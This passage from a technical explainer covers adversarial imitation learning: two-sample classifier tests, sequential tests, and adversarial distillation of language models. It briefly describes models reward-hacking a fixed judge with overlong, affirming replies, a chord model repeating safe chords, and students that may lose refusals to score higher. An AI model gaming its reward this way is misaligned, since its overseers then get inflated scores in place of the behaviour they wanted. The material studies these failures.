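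If the two distributions of totals are within a Wasserstein distance of ε, the expected totals differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst fraction α of runs differ by at most ε/α. The risk-sensitive versions of GAIL target the average over the worst runs, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that these versions train memoryless policies, while the best solution generally needs memory.

Matching the totals in total variation can be as hard as matching whole runs, because a reward can give each combination of step, state and action its own power of ten, so that the total identifies the run. In Wasserstein distance, if the environment is known, the number of demonstrations needed is on the order of H²/ε², however many states and actions there are. For a fixed ε, doubling H from 6 to 12 quadruples H²/ε², while the number of demonstrations that can be too few to match whole runs rises from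 99,999 to almost 100 billion.

Lazzati and Metelli tested two algorithms on 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the running total as an extra input. RS-KT uses knowledge of the environment to find the policy whose totals best match the recorded ones. With history-dependent demonstrators, the average Wasserstein errors were:

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
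|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

Ordinary cloning hardly improved after 300 demonstrations because its policy has no memory. When the demonstrator was also memoryless, ordinary cloning did slightly better than the other two algorithms, so using the running total can make imitation worse. All of these environments are tiny, and neither of the other two algorithms is adversarial.

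The method also depends on knowing the right reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the environment is known, a number of demonstrations polynomial in S, A (the number of actions) and H is enough to match the totals of every per-step reward at once, but they have no practical algorithm for this. Even matching all these totals would not guarantee the right order of events. The demonstrator who consults a supervisor at every tenth step does so ten times in 100 steps, and so does an imitator that consults at each of the first ten steps and never again.

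## Testing a finished imitator with a newly trained classifier

During adversarial training, the imitator changes every round, and the discriminator often receives only single steps. Once training is over, a developer can freeze the imitator and train a new classifier against it for as long as necessary. The new classifier can take as input whole runs, the pedestrian's position, or anything else in the recordings. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) works out the test's error rates and applies it to generated images.

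### The five steps

1. Collect equal numbers of examples from the demonstrator and the imitator, and label each with its source. An example can be a state-action pair, a window of several steps or a whole run.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to give the probability that an example is the imitator's.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, counting any output above ½ as the answer "imitator".
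5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

The test set has to be separate because a large network can memorise its training examples and reach 100% accuracy on them even if the imitator is a perfect copy. If the examples are single steps, all steps from the same run should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier can recognise runs it has already seen.

If the two distributions are equal, each of the classifier's answers has an even chance of being right. Its accuracy on n independent test examples then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.016, so the classifier's accuracy against a perfect imitator exceeds 52.6% in only 5% of tests. Rejecting every imitator above that threshold therefore gives a false alarm rate, or significance level α, of 5%.

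The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's Theorem 1 gives

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, or 1.645 at the 5% level. The numerator measures how far the expected accuracy lies above the rejection line, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a single answer. With 1,000 test examples, the test detects a classifier accuracy of 55% about 94% of the time, but an accuracy of 51% only 16% of the time. Solving the formula for n gives the sample sizes for 80% power at the 5% level:

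| True accuracy of the classifier | Smallest TV this allows | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 150 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 620 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | 62,000 |

The classifier also needs training examples, separate from those used in the test. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more of the data for training, which leaves less for the test.

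### Accuracy above chance and accuracy at chance

As with any discriminator, an accuracy of *a* implies a total variation distance of at least 2*a* − 1, but sampling error weakens this bound when accuracy is measured on a finite test set. If a classifier gets 60% of 1,000 test examples right, then with 95% confidence its true accuracy is at least 57%, and the total variation distance is at least 0.14. This holds regardless of how the classifier was found or whether a better one exists.

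If the new classifier's accuracy is at chance, that doesn't put an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV), because its class may not contain a rule that can tell the imitator's outputs from real ones, as would happen with a pseudorandom imitator. It doesn't even bound d_F, since training may have stopped too early or used too few examples to find the best rule in the class.

For the same reason, the gap a discriminator shows during adversarial training is only a lower bound on d_F, so it can't replace d_F in the guarantees about costs or special families of imitators.

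Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use 2a − 1 as an estimate of TV and show exactly how far it falls short:

TV − (2a − 1) = 2 · (the classifier's error − the lowest possible error)

For the two drivers with Gaussian speeds, TV is 0.19 and the best possible accuracy is 59.5%. A classifier that reaches only 55% accuracy gives a TV estimate of 0.10. In practice, nobody can use the formula to correct this estimate, because the lowest possible error is unknown.

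For some families, though, the shortfall provably shrinks as the training data grow. If both distributions are Gaussian, the best classifier is quadratic, so Tao and colleagues train one on the inputs, their squares and their products. In one dimension, with variance 1 and means at μ and −μ, the expected shortfall is at most on the order of

μ^(−1/3) · (log n / n)^(2/3)

where n is the number of training examples from each side. Eight times as much data cuts this to about a quarter, ignoring the logarithm. But the bound gets worse as μ approaches zero, and a good imitator is one whose distribution nearly coincides with the demonstrator's. Measuring the classifier's error on a finite test set also adds an error of order 1/√n, which shrinks more slowly.

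Tao and colleagues suggest that we can consider the two distributions similar if no classifier yields a large lower bound. This is reasonable only if we have reason to believe that one of the classifiers was close to the best possible.

### Generated images

Lopez-Paz and Oquab first tried the test on data where they knew whether the two samples differed. They trained a network with just 20 hidden neurons to tell apart machine learning conference papers from different fields, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience. The test detected the difference in essentially all of 500 trials, using between 138 and 394 test papers and a significance level of 1%. When both samples came from the same field, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

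They then trained many DCGANs on photographs of bedrooms and faces, varying the size of both networks and the length of training. They compared each generator's images with 10,000 photographs it had not been trained on. Classifiers given the raw pixels were almost always right, however good the images looked, because every generator left faint checkerboard patterns.

When the classifiers instead received features from a network pre-trained on natural photographs, the scores distinguished good generators from poor ones. The choice of features determines which differences affect the score, so features that leave out a harmless checkerboard pattern could also leave out an important difference.

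Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure as training a fresh discriminator on fresh data. They warn that a GAN's original discriminator may have over-fitted to particular flaws in its generator's images, which would make it a poor test. Bai and colleagues cite this analysis when they remark that well-trained discriminators can often tell GAN output from real data. Since 20 hidden neurons were enough, size probably did not limit the much larger discriminators used in training.

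### A request for help in one episode out of a hundred

The delivery robot's demonstrator asks for help in 1% of episodes and the imitator never does, so even the best classifier can reach an accuracy of only 50.5%. Distinguishing that accuracy from chance takes about 62,000 test episodes, 31,000 from each side. With that many episodes, the classifier gets about 310 more answers right than expected by chance, compared with a standard deviation of about 125 from random variation.

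Counting requests for help takes far fewer episodes than testing with a classifier. If the demonstrator asks for help in 1% of episodes and the imitator asked at the same rate, the chance of seeing no request from the imitator in 300 episodes would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So 300 episodes without a request are enough to conclude, at the 5% level, that the imitator asks less often than the demonstrator.

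That calculation treats the demonstrator's rate as known. If the tester has to estimate it too, about 670 episodes from each side are enough. With that many, the demonstrator's episodes have an 80% chance of containing at least five requests. If the imitator and the demonstrator made requests equally often, the chance that five requests would all be the demonstrator's is 1 in 32. The total is about 1,340 episodes, 1/46 of the number the accuracy test needs.

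Part of the difference comes from measuring accuracy, which gives every episode the same weight. But 99% of the demonstrator's episodes contain almost no evidence, so the classifier's answers on them mostly add noise. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that right-or-wrong scores can have high variance and that their approach also works with other losses.

The rest comes from having to find the relevant difference. A thousand of the demonstrator's episodes contain about ten requests. A network has to pick these out from all the other patterns that differ by chance between two samples of that size, while a person who already suspects the problem only has to count the requests.

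An audit of a named behaviour should therefore measure that behaviour directly. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, with a detector that receives a finished text. Like the interrogator, someone testing an imitator can often choose the situations it faces. Suppose the demonstrator asks for help in half of all deliveries with an unreadable label. If the imitator makes five such deliveries without asking for help, that is enough evidence that it asks less often than the demonstrator, because an imitator that asked equally often would have only a 3% chance of making no requests.

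A general classifier is still useful for finding differences that nobody has thought of. It will find the large or frequent ones first, and may miss a rare difference even when that difference matters more.

### Testing as the data arrive

The power formula assumes that the tester fixes the sample size in advance. In practice people test, collect more data and test again. If the imitator is a perfect copy, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

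Sequential tests avoid this by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the two distributions are equal. A large e-value is evidence of a difference because, by Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds 1/α is at most α when there is no difference (*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, 2026). *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) multiplies the e-values of successive batches and rejects equality once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α no matter how often the tester checks the result. A related test by Lhéritier and Cazals (2018), described in *Advanced Tutorial* (2025), works with nonparametric classifiers that output probabilities, such as decision trees.

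In a simple version, the tester tosses a fair coin to choose the source of each new example. The classifier assigns a probability to each source, and the tester multiplies a running product by twice the probability assigned to the true source. If the distributions are equal, this factor averages 1 whatever probabilities the classifier assigns. If they differ, each example increases the logarithm of the product on average by log 2 minus the classifier's loss, the same gap that appears in GAIL's training.

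In the robot example, if the classifier already uses requests to distinguish the demonstrator from the imitator, each request doubles the product. Each episode without a request changes it by about half a percent, up or down. Five requests multiply the product by 32, enough to pass 20, and the demonstrator makes that many in about 500 episodes. Including the imitator's episodes, the test takes about 1,000 on average, nearly as few as counting requests. It would take longer if the classifier had to learn about requests during the test. A product that stays below 20 is no more evidence that the imitator is close to the demonstrator than an accuracy of 50% is.

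### Checking the classifier

Physicists face the same ambiguity when they use neural networks to imitate slow simulations of particle collisions. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random real example as more likely to be real than a random generated one. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) review the physicists' methods in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* and point out that an AUC near 0.5 can mean either that the generator is faithful or that the classifier has failed to learn.

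Their closure test can reveal some failures. The classifier's output gives an estimate of the ratio

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

where P is the demonstrator's distribution and Q the imitator's. If the estimate is right, weighting each of the imitator's examples by w should reproduce the demonstrator's distribution. The tester checks this one variable at a time. Diefenbacher and colleagues take any visible mismatch as a sign that the classifier is unreliable, but agreement on single variables doesn't prove that it is reliable.

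The robot is an exception to their rule. Even with a perfect classifier, reweighting can't produce a request for help, because none of the imitator's episodes contains one. The remaining mismatch in requests would be the imitator's fault. The weights on the imitator's episodes would look excellent, because they would all be 0.99. The omission would be visible only in the weights on the demonstrator's episodes, where w is infinite for the 1% that contain a request. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend comparing the weights on both samples, which would reveal the problem.

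They also note that no generator is exactly right, so any test will find some difference given enough samples. They recommend measuring how large the differences are and where they occur. They combine classifiers with subject-specific checks, such as whether generated collisions conserve energy.

Another safeguard is to test the classifier on deliberately planted flaws. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) did this in *PaMIR*, a benchmark of loan records, with two flawed generators. One copied real rows and added a little noise. The other drew every column independently, which destroyed the relations between columns. The classifier detected both, with AUCs of 1.000 and 0.853. A widely used quality score rated the second generator higher, at 0.953 against 0.848, although its rows made no sense as a whole. The perfect AUC for the first generator is weaker evidence against it than it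 appears, because the noise had turned 17 columns of whole-number codes into fractions.

For the robot, a tester could take half of the demonstrator's recordings, replace the episodes that contain requests for help with ordinary ones, and train the classifier to tell the altered half from the other. If it can't, its failure to tell the imitator from the demonstrator is no evidence that the imitator asks for help. Success would show only that the classifier can detect this particular omission.

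### Language models told to write like people

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models write replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on equal numbers of human and generated messages and measured its accuracy on messages held out from training.

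When the models received a description of the user, BERT's accuracy never fell below 85%, so TV was at least about 0.7. Adding examples of the user's posts and relevant context helped the models most. With the best set-up for each model, BERT's accuracy on models without instruction tuning mostly fell to 75–85%. Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each message and kept the one that a simpler classifier rated most likely to be human. This usually lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%. They summarise BERT's accuracy against the best methods as 70–80%, which still implies a TV of at least 0.4.

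Some of that distance may come from the instructions, because the models had to reply in a single sentence and word count was one of the features that distinguished their replies from human ones. Most of the models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Replies chosen to look human were less similar in meaning to what the user had written, so lower classifier accuracy did not make them better copies of that person's replies.

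In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave different judges the same 557 pairs of conversations. In each pair, a human interrogator talked to a person in one conversation and to an AI system in the other, and the judge had to say which was which. The AI systems were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 405B and Eliza, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|
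| Classifier based on word frequencies | 47% |
| Human interrogators | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% |
| DistilBERT, trained on these conversations | 78% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89% |

The word-frequency classifier alone would have shown no difference, and the human interrogators alone would have suggested a slight one. Comparing two conversations is easier than judging one, so 2a − 1 doesn't apply directly to these figures. If the conversations in a pair are independent, the best accuracy on pairs is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. GPTZero's 89% then implies a TV of at least 0.54 between single conversations. Its 77% accuracy on single conversations gives almost the same bound, 0.55.

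Different judges did best against different imitators. When the AI system was told to play an introverted college student, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, and the human interrogators' fell from 69% to 40%. The 40% is also evidence of a difference between the AI system and real people, because reversing every answer would give 60%. GPTZero remained accurate against this persona but scored only 59% against Eliza, which both language models in the table identified every time.

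A classifier trained on other people's writing can also be misleading. Schnell describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing. A test of an imitator should therefore use recordings of the demonstrator it is meant to copy.

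The classifier should also be new. For *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, researchers trained a classifier to tell authentic historical passages from imitations by a range of models. They removed punctuation that might reveal the source and matched the passages' lengths. The classifier was right 88% of the time on held-out text, and 90% on text from models it had not been trained on. Even so, they advise against giving much weight to the score it assigns a model, because fine-tuning seems to improve that score fairly easily.

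## Adversarial imitation in language-model training

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. This is called knowledge distillation, and in it the teacher is the demonstrator and the student is the imitator. Companies that sell access to a large model usually supply only its text, not the probabilities behind it, so the standard method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. This method has the same weakness as behavioural cloning, because the student learns to continue the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. In 2025 and 2026 several groups revived GAIL's remedy by training language models against a discriminator.

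### A discriminator for whole answers

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which turns a prompt and a complete answer into a single score, D. Training has two stages:

1. In a warm-up of one pass through the data, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score them above the student's.
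2. In two further passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt. A policy-gradient algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. After each such update, the discriminator trains on the new answers.

The discriminator always compares two answers to the same prompt, and its loss is

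−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As in GAIL, a discriminator that cannot separate the two has a loss of log 2.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what the best score would be if the discriminator could be any function. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

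D(x,y) = log( P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ) + c(x)

Here P is the teacher, Q is the student, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average reward. The remaining term is the log-density ratio, and its average over the student's own answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Apart from GRPO's rescaling, training against a perfect discriminator therefore moves the student in the direction that lowers reverse KL, which hardly penalises the student for leaving out answers the teacher would give.

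In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the teacher's distribution over ten possible outputs had several peaks, but the student could represent only a single bell curve. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability across all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could reach. Chi and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a small model may do better by learning part of the teacher's behaviour well. But it is also mode dropping, which is a drawback for a developer who needs the rest of that behaviour.

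### A student that outscores its teacher

The main experiments used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The five students came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. To evaluate them, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the student's answers were rated as highly as GPT-4o's.

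These are the scores for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets. Only the LMSYS test set comes from the same source as the training data.

| Model | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, the teacher | 51.7 (329) | 49.8 (149) | 49.7 (189) | 49.9 (379) |
| Student before distillation | 50.0 (322) | 49.1 (202) | 49.4 (252) | 50.0 (475) |
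| Student after fine-tuning | 50.6 (319) | 48.2 (151) | 49.4 (200) | 49.7 (403) |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 (439) | 50.4 (263) | 51.1 (284) | 51.6 (500) |

With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD scored higher than fine-tuning for every student on every test set. Human annotators also preferred its answers to those of the fine-tuned and original students. In almost every comparison, GAD's answers won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

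But the student scored above its teacher on all four sets, while a perfect copy would have matched the teacher's score. The score is also a poor measure of resemblance because it hardly differs between the teacher and a student that has never seen the teacher's answers. On Vicuna, the original student was already 0.1 points ahead of the teacher.

Answer length is more informative. The fine-tuned student's answers were about as long as the teacher's, while the GAD student's were a third longer than the teacher's on LMSYS and three quarters longer on Dolly. The models could write at most 1,536 tokens, so length divided by 1,536 is a discriminator with values from 0 to 1. On LMSYS, its average differs by 0.07 between the teacher and the GAD student, so the total variation distance between them is at least about 0.07. The true distance is probably much larger, since this test uses only average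 length. The student's average length on LMSYS rose from 322 to 439 tokens with GAD, although Chi and colleagues write that GAD preserves the student's original length distribution.

The GAD student also shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher than the fine-tuned student did. Chi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning memorises local wording while GAD learns the teacher's overall style. That may be true, but they did not measure overall style separately from the judge's score.

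GAD depends on keeping the two networks balanced. For the 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the LMSYS score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. In theory, a larger discriminator can detect more differences, but if it separates the two sources too easily, its scores may give the student little guidance on how to improve.

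### A critic that reasons before it chooses

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models to solve reasoning problems using only expert answers. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), replaces the numerical score with a critic that writes out its reasoning. The policy also reasons before answering, but the critic sees only the question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

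In the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 if the critic declares a tie. The critic therefore earns the most on average by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the expert answers came from GPT-5. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 varied mathematical problems. For poetry, the experts were the authors of about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to match each one. The results below are for Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and 7 billion on the other tasks:

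| Method | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not possible |

On Countdown, RARO came close to the method that used an answer checker, but on DeepMath it was almost nine points behind. It still beat every other method that worked without a checker, the best of which reached 49.3% on DeepMath.

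These figures also set lower bounds on the model's distance from the expert. Every expert answer in Countdown is correct, because the researchers discarded problems that GPT-5 could not solve. The probability of a correct answer is therefore 1 for the expert and 0.544 for the model, so the total variation distance is at least about 0.46. For poetry, GPT-5 preferred the expert's poem 75% of the time, assuming it always had to choose. By the bound for accuracy on pairs, the distance is at least 0.29. RARO moved the model closer to the expert on correctness, which is what most people want from a mathematical model, but a perfect copy of the Countdown expert would get every answer right.

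The researchers needed several techniques to stabilise training. One network plays both policy and critic, so improvements in one role may help the other. Half of the critic's examples come from a replay buffer of all past answers, because the policy otherwise learned to rotate through a set of tricks, returning to each after the critic had forgotten it. On DeepMath, with the smallest model, removing these components one at a time gave these accuracies, each with a standard error of about 2 points:

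| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

A critic that did not reason ended up declaring a tie every time, so the policy received a reward of 0.6 whatever it wrote and stopped learning. A perfect imitator could also produce a tie every time. Even with the full method, about 70% of the critic's outputs were ties after about 150 steps. Since the final model solved only 41% of test problems, many of those ties probably involved a wrong answer that the critic failed to recognise.

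Training was less stable on poetry, where the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated. Cai and colleagues do not know how much of this instability arises because several styles of poem are equally good and how much comes from a fault in training.

### Doing without the discriminator

A discriminator that trains alongside the student takes up memory, slows training and needs careful balancing. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes it. Before any training, the student answers each prompt once, and the method pairs each answer with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, it trains the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the teacher's answers relative to the student's old ones.

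For a student with 7 billion parameters, this took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory per processor. In GPT-4o's ratings, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, so small differences in how the two groups ran the judge could explain part of that lead.

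The old answers have to be the student's own. Using another model's answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and using deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. Using fresh answers from the student partway through training also lowered the score. Chen and colleagues explain that by then the student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the contrast is weaker. For the same reason, they recommend SODA only for students much weaker than their teachers.

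None of this shows that SODA produces a closer copy, and its objective generally doesn't aim at one. DPO treats β·log(Q/Q_warm) as the score of an answer, where Q_warm is the student after the warm-up and the setting β controls how strongly training holds the student to it. The best score for telling the teacher's answers from the original student's is the log-density ratio, as in the theorem of Ma and colleagues. Setting the two equal gives the ideal result of SODA's training:

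Q ∝ Q_warm · (P / Q_original)^(1/β)

The optimal student's distribution equals the teacher's if β is 1 and the warm-up changed nothing. A smaller β exaggerates every difference between the teacher and the original student. Suppose every answer is either hedged or confident, and the student hedges 10% of the time both before and after the warm-up. With β = 0.1, the value Cai and colleagues used in their DPO comparison, a teacher that hedges 20% of the time would produce an optimal student that hedges 99.7% of the time. If the teacher hedges 5% of the time, the optimal student hedges about once in 16,000 answers. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but lowering the loss moves the student closer to the optimum, which does not necessarily move it closer to the teacher.

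### A discriminator with a longer memory

Ma and colleagues keep the discriminator and try to make it steadier. In GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, so it can lose the ability to detect a fault that the student has stopped showing but could show again. Their method, persistent negatives, stores 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student and uses them for half of each discriminator batch. The student still learns only from its new answers.

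The paper illustrates the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the current student gives it 20% of the time. The best discriminator would then score A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If the discriminator instead compares the teacher with an equal mix of current and stored student answers, and the stored answers are half A and half B, the gap falls to 2.01. The student still learns to prefer A, but one unusual batch has less influence on the reward.

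Ma and colleagues' method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets. The average gain for each student-judge pair was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. They point out that the 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers.

The discriminator's accuracy is how often it scores the teacher's answer above a fresh one from the student. In one training run with 748 updates, the accuracy of GAD's discriminator fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41.4%. With persistent negatives, accuracy fell below 50% once, with a low of 46.1%. Reversing the discriminator's scores at the 41.4% low would have raised its accuracy to 58.6%. The discriminator was therefore not the best in its class at that point, and its failure was not evidence that the student resembled the teacher.

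The store holds 4,096 comparisons, which cover only about 16 steps. If a fault disappears for longer than that, the comparisons that show it drop out of the store, whereas RARO's buffer keeps every past answer.

### Fixed judges and discriminators that keep learning

A developer could avoid adversarial training by using a fixed judge to reward answers that resemble the demonstrator's. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tried this with everyday conversations written by people. The model predicted the next reply, and a fixed language model scored the prediction on how similar it was in meaning to the real reply and how much of that reply's information it contained.

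The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before replying. Meanwhile the model became worse at predicting what people had really said:

| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Replies preferred to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Fixed judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Fixed judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
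| Log-probability of real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The preferences come from two annotators who compared 100 samples without knowing which reply was real. Models trained against the judge wrote long, overeager replies full of needless affirmations and details. Gandhi and colleagues tried several scoring rubrics, and the models usually exploited them in the same way.

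Reasoning worsened results when the model was trained against the judge and improved them when the training objective was the probability of the real reply. The −10.2 figure may overstate the damage, because the calculation for a model that reasons averages the log-probability over sampled lines of reasoning, and this average is at most the true log-probability.

Gandhi and colleagues did not test a discriminator that learns during training, but Chi and colleagues compared one with a fixed discriminator. They trained the fixed discriminator on a frozen student and then left it unchanged. A new student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The discriminator that kept learning remained stable for thousands of steps. This is good evidence that updating helps, because both versions learned from the same teacher. But the student trained against the updated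 discriminator also gave longer answers than the teacher, so updating reduced the problem without eliminating it.

A discriminator can also help keep a model from exploiting another reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony with the melody, the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that almost always fit. A KL penalty for departing from a reference model did not prevent this. They added a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with those in the training data, where such repetition is rare. In simulations and sessions with 12 expert musicians, the new version played more varied chords and adapted faster, and the musicians felt more in control.

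After the first 200 steps, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator only when its average reward, −log(1 − D), exceeded 1, to keep it from getting too far ahead. If D is the same for every sequence, that threshold is a D of about 0.63, which means the discriminator gives the model's chords a better than even probability of being real. The schedule therefore affects how convincing the chords appear during training.

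The discriminator receives the chords without the melody, so it cannot detect when the model plays a realistic sequence to the wrong tune. The reward for harmony has to discourage that mismatch. Similarly, a driving discriminator that doesn't receive the pedestrian's position cannot detect misplaced caution.

### Refusals and expressions of uncertainty

Most of these studies measured how good the answers were, which is different from how closely they resembled the demonstrator's:

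| Study | Main measurements | Evidence about closeness to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | GPT-4o's ratings, human preference | Answer length and shared wording, both further from the teacher than after fine-tuning |
| Cai and colleagues | Accuracy, GPT-5's preference between poems | Lower bounds on the distance |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o's ratings | None |
| Ma and colleagues | Ratings by three judges | Discriminator accuracy, sometimes below chance |
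| Gandhi and colleagues | Probability of real replies, human preference | Direct, since higher probability means lower forward KL |
| Wu and colleagues | Harmony, variety, musicians' ratings | Variety, but a varied player may still differ from the musicians in the data |

None of the six papers reports, among its main results, whether the imitator refuses requests or admits uncertainty as often as its demonstrator. These may be the most important behaviours for a chatbot's safety, yet a student could get higher ratings by losing them. In the GAD experiments, GPT-4o was prompted to rate answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Suppose the teacher refuses 1% of requests, and GPT-4o gives each refusal 2 out of 10 and the reference answer 8. A student that also refuses scores 20 on those requests. A student that complies and is rated equal to the reference scores 50 on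 them, which raises its overall score by 0.3 points. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's score to choose which version of each student to report, so any preference for compliance would have influenced that choice.

Ma and colleagues explain persistent negatives with an example that has a correct answer, an invented one and an "unhelpful refusal". The student shifts abruptly from inventing answers to refusing, and the stored comparisons keep the discriminator from forgetting the invented ones. The refusal also counts as a fault in this example, which is appropriate if the teacher would have answered. A good discriminator should reward a refusal when the teacher would have refused too, but their experiments do not test this case separately.

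GAD's discriminator always compares answers to the same prompt, which gives it an advantage over one that compares pooled behaviour. If the teacher refuses a request and the student complies, the difference is easy to detect, however rare such requests are. But as with the delivery robot's requests for help, the student has to produce a refusal before the discriminator can reward it. If the student refuses such a request 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no refusal, and in those groups GRPO can only compare compliant answers with each other. The warm-up matters because fine-tuning on the teacher's refusals makes refusals more likely even if the student never produces one itself.

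A developer could test this directly by collecting new requests that the teacher consistently refuses or answers with a clear statement of doubt, then counting how often the student does the same before the warm-up, after the warm-up and after adversarial training. Comparing the last two counts would show whether the adversarial stage restored these behaviours or removed them.

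## Next-token prediction and bounded distinguishers

The warm-up in generative adversarial distillation is ordinary next-token training, in which a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that, under strong assumptions, this training can be enough to defeat every discriminator up to a chosen size, even though it uses no discriminator. Anyone with a successful discriminator could use it to improve the model's predictions, so if a slightly larger network cannot predict better, no such discriminator exists.

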